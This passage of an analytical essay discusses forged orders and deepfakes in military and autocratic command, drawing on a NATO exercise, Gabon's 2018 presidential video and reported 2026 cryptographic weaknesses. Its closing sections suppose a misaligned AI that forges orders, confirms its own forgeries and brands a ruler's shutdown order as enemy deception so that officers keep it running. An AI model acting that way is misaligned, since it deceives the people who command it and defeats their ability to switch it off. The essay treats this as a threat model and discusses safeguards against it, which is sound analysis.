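The legality test still works against AI forgery because it never depended on the voice giving the order, but AI could weaken it indirectly by supplying false facts. For example, a fabricated video could show a bomb in a lorry that is actually carrying refugees, which could make an illegal order to fire on it look legal.

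These checks all depend on something other than the quality of the message. *Pyrite or Panic* (Wilde, 2025) similarly argues that institutions can provide safeguards against deepfakes that digital tools can't. If so, AI does the most damage where subordinates trust an order because they recognize the person giving it. Hafez al-Asad gave orders by telephone to men who couldn't easily ring him back, so a copy of his voice would have been much easier to exploit than that of a ruler who required a signed paper and a second officer's confirmation. Both ways of giving orders are found in autocracies, so AI may widen the differences in vulnerability among autocracies more than the difference between autocracies and democracies.

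### A NATO exercise with a false news report

In late 2025, NATO ran an exercise to see how AI-made content affects military planning. Experienced planners received accurate situation reports alongside deepfakes and had to work out which to trust. According to Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military’s deepfake weakness*, they repeatedly ignored the accurate reports in favour of one fabricated news video, which led them to order military action against a fictional region.

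This account comes from Reality Defender, which made the deepfakes and sells software for detecting them. The company concluded that armed forces urgently need such software. Its account omits the number of planners and includes no comparison with a similar group that didn't see the video. The participants also knew they were in an exercise, where the organisers invent all the news and expect people to react to it. A planner who acts on a false report in an exercise may be more careful with real missiles.

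The video was also not a forged order, since the planners had authority to order the attack. The exercise gives some support to the fear that deepfakes can mislead commanders under time pressure. Tucker (2026), in *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, reports a similar warning from an American special operations leader. But the exercise tested the people who give orders, so it provides no evidence about whether obedient subordinates are easier to fool.

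### Gabon and the president's video

People who know that software can fake a video may also reject a real one. Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon, whose family had held power since 1967, went abroad for medical treatment in October 2018 and stayed out of public view. In December the vice-president announced that Bongo had suffered a stroke. On New Year's Eve the government released a video of his customary address. He looked stiff, and Mother Jones' *The Bizarre and Terrifying Case of the “Deepfake” Video* (2019) counted about 13 blinks in two minutes, less than half the normal rate. A political rival called the video a deepfake. A week later, soldiers launched a failed coup, citing the video's strangeness as proof that something was wrong with the president.

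Of the experts Mother Jones consulted, Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist, thought something looked wrong with the video, while the detection company Deeptrace Labs didn't believe it was a deepfake. Neither was certain. According to MIT Technology Review, later forensic work found no alteration. MIT's *Deepfakes have shaken governments abroad* attributes Bongo's appearance to make-up, poor health and cosmetic surgery. An interviewee in The Ballot's *Don't Trust Your Eyes, Don't Trust Your Ears* says experts can't confirm that the video was a deepfake but haven't ruled it out. The video was therefore probably genuine, in which case dismissing it as a fake would be a false rejection.

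The soldiers who attempted the coup wanted to show that Bongo was unfit to rule, and a genuine video of him looking ill would have served that purpose as well as a fake. So Gabon is good evidence that people may disbelieve a real message from their ruler, but weaker evidence that belief in a deepfake caused the coup attempt.

The regime had made its own message hard to believe. It had censored Gabonese news sites that questioned Bongo's health, according to Internet Without Borders' *Gabon*. It also had a motive to hide his condition, because the constitution required an election within 60 days if he was unfit. In a country with a freer press, reporters who had met the president could have said whether he was well.

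A broadcast from the ruler can help to end a deception, as in Madrid in 1981 and Ankara in 2016, but plotters could now tell their troops that such a broadcast was an AI forgery. Officers who already expect official lies may believe the plotters, or may wait too long to act. A ruler can still rebut the claim by appearing in person before his troops, or by having ministers, judges and journalists vouch for him separately. An autocrat who has silenced those people has fewer ways to prove that he is alive and free.

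### Codes, and the weaknesses announced in December 2026

Cryptographic codes protect against forged orders better than recognizing the sender's face does. To sign a message digitally, the sender uses a secret key to add a mathematical mark, which anyone with the matching public key can check. A forger who perfectly copies a general's voice still can't produce the mark without the general's secret key, unless the mathematics has a weakness.

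On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at the two AI companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that the US government's post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers, rely on different mathematics and remain sound. Both companies plan to move their own systems to these standards by mid-2027.

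Official warnings that week differed in tone. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), the National Security Agency, which protects American government communications, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. In a joint statement with two other agencies the same day, it reported no immediate and widespread threat. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets.

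The companies named no algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether the weaknesses affect signatures, which prove who sent a message, or only encryption, which keeps it secret. If they affect signatures, someone who exploited them might send a forged order that passes every automatic check. Recipients would then face the same problem as the American radio stations that received a false alert with the correct code word in 1971.

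Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used one of the company's AI models to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack affected no systems in use, and no public evidence so far shows that anyone has forged an order this way.

Random code words on paper in a sealed envelope don't depend on this mathematics. An army that still sends its most important codes by courier would be safe from such a discovery, while an administration that signs thousands of instructions a day by computer would have to replace its software. Couriers are slower and computer signatures are more typical of a modern bureaucracy, but rich states, authoritarian or not, can use both.

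### A misaligned AI as the forger

No misaligned AI is known to have taken command of soldiers or police with a forged order. Applying the two claims to such an AI is therefore conjecture, though the history of human forgers offers some guidance.

An AI that could write the orders, imitate the minister and answer questions itself would need fewer helpers who might betray it than a human plotter would. It also wouldn't fear execution. Informers and terror, two of the main tools of coup-proofing, would therefore do less to stop it than to stop a human plotter.

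An AI forger would also have weaknesses. It couldn't carry a paper order to a barracks, stand in front of a regiment or turn a key unless it persuaded or paid people to do so. This is possible, since callers have persuaded Russian pensioners they never met to burn recruitment offices. But those callers mostly found civilians, who couldn't show an officer the right pass.

An autocracy could suit such an AI well, because there may be only one centre to deceive and few people entitled to object. This is close to Harari's reason for calling dictators a weak spot. If the AI could send messages in the ruler's name, officers used to secret and criminal orders would have little reason to doubt even strange ones. A more suspicious autocrat might be much harder to exploit. He could require his commanders to come to the palace for important orders, or to wait for a courier they know. Software can't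 meet those demands, so a forged message wouldn't be enough even if the officer noticed nothing wrong with it.

A rule-of-law state has more people who can independently refuse an order, and courts and newspapers that may expose a false one. An AI that needed hundreds of officers to overthrow the government would have to get past many of these safeguards. But it might need only something routine, such as a payment, a password or permission to keep a computer running. A clerk can legally approve such things, so the legality test wouldn't help, and officials carry out many such instructions every day without speaking to anyone. If one careless recipient is enough, having many independent offices gives the forger many chances to find one.

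Those offices may also be less independent than they look. If ten agencies each ask the same AI model whether an order is genuine or legal, the same error can mislead all of them, just as all ten units in the earlier example trusted the same stolen code. If the model itself forged the order, consulting it ten times provides no more protection than consulting it once.

The answer seems to depend on what the forged orders are meant to achieve. People willing to refuse orders independently protect best against a seizure of power that needs wide cooperation, while physical confirmation of orders protects best against a single dangerous act. A state can have both, and nuclear forces in some democracies already do. But few states of any kind could require physical confirmation for ordinary police or office work.

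### An AI that confirms orders

A government might use an AI system to confirm orders. An officer would send it any order he received, and the system would compare the order with the records at headquarters and reply within seconds. This would remove much of what discourages checking, because the system would not take offence, could answer everyone at once, and could have access to information about secret operations that a duty officer might lack.

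In the earlier model, if an AI system removed the penalty for asking, cut the effort of asking to a tenth, and still exposed 90% of forgeries, the threshold for checking in the service that is hard on questions would fall from 19% to about 0.1%. Officers in a fearful army would then check almost everything. This might be the best safeguard an autocracy could have against human forgers outside the system.

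But the same officers would be helpless if the system itself were misaligned. It could confirm its own forgeries, so officers who checked more faithfully would obey them more reliably. It could also tell them that genuine orders were false. Most dangerously, it could report the ruler's order to switch it off as an enemy deception. Officers who never acted without confirmation would then keep the system running against the ruler's wishes, believing that they were protecting him.

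Distrust might push a ruler towards this arrangement, because a system with no family ties to the army and no visible ambitions could look safer to him than a general. If he had already weakened every institution that might inspect the system, nobody would be well placed to tell him he was wrong. A democracy could adopt the same system to save time and money, but its courts, auditors and legislators would have more opportunity to examine it, if they had the right to do so and didn't rely on it for their answers.

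The danger is smaller if the AI can only delay an order and a person must confirm it through a channel the AI doesn't control. For example, if a ruler keeps a paper code for shutting the system down and several commanders have copies in their safes, he could prove that his order was real even if every screen in headquarters labeled it a forgery.
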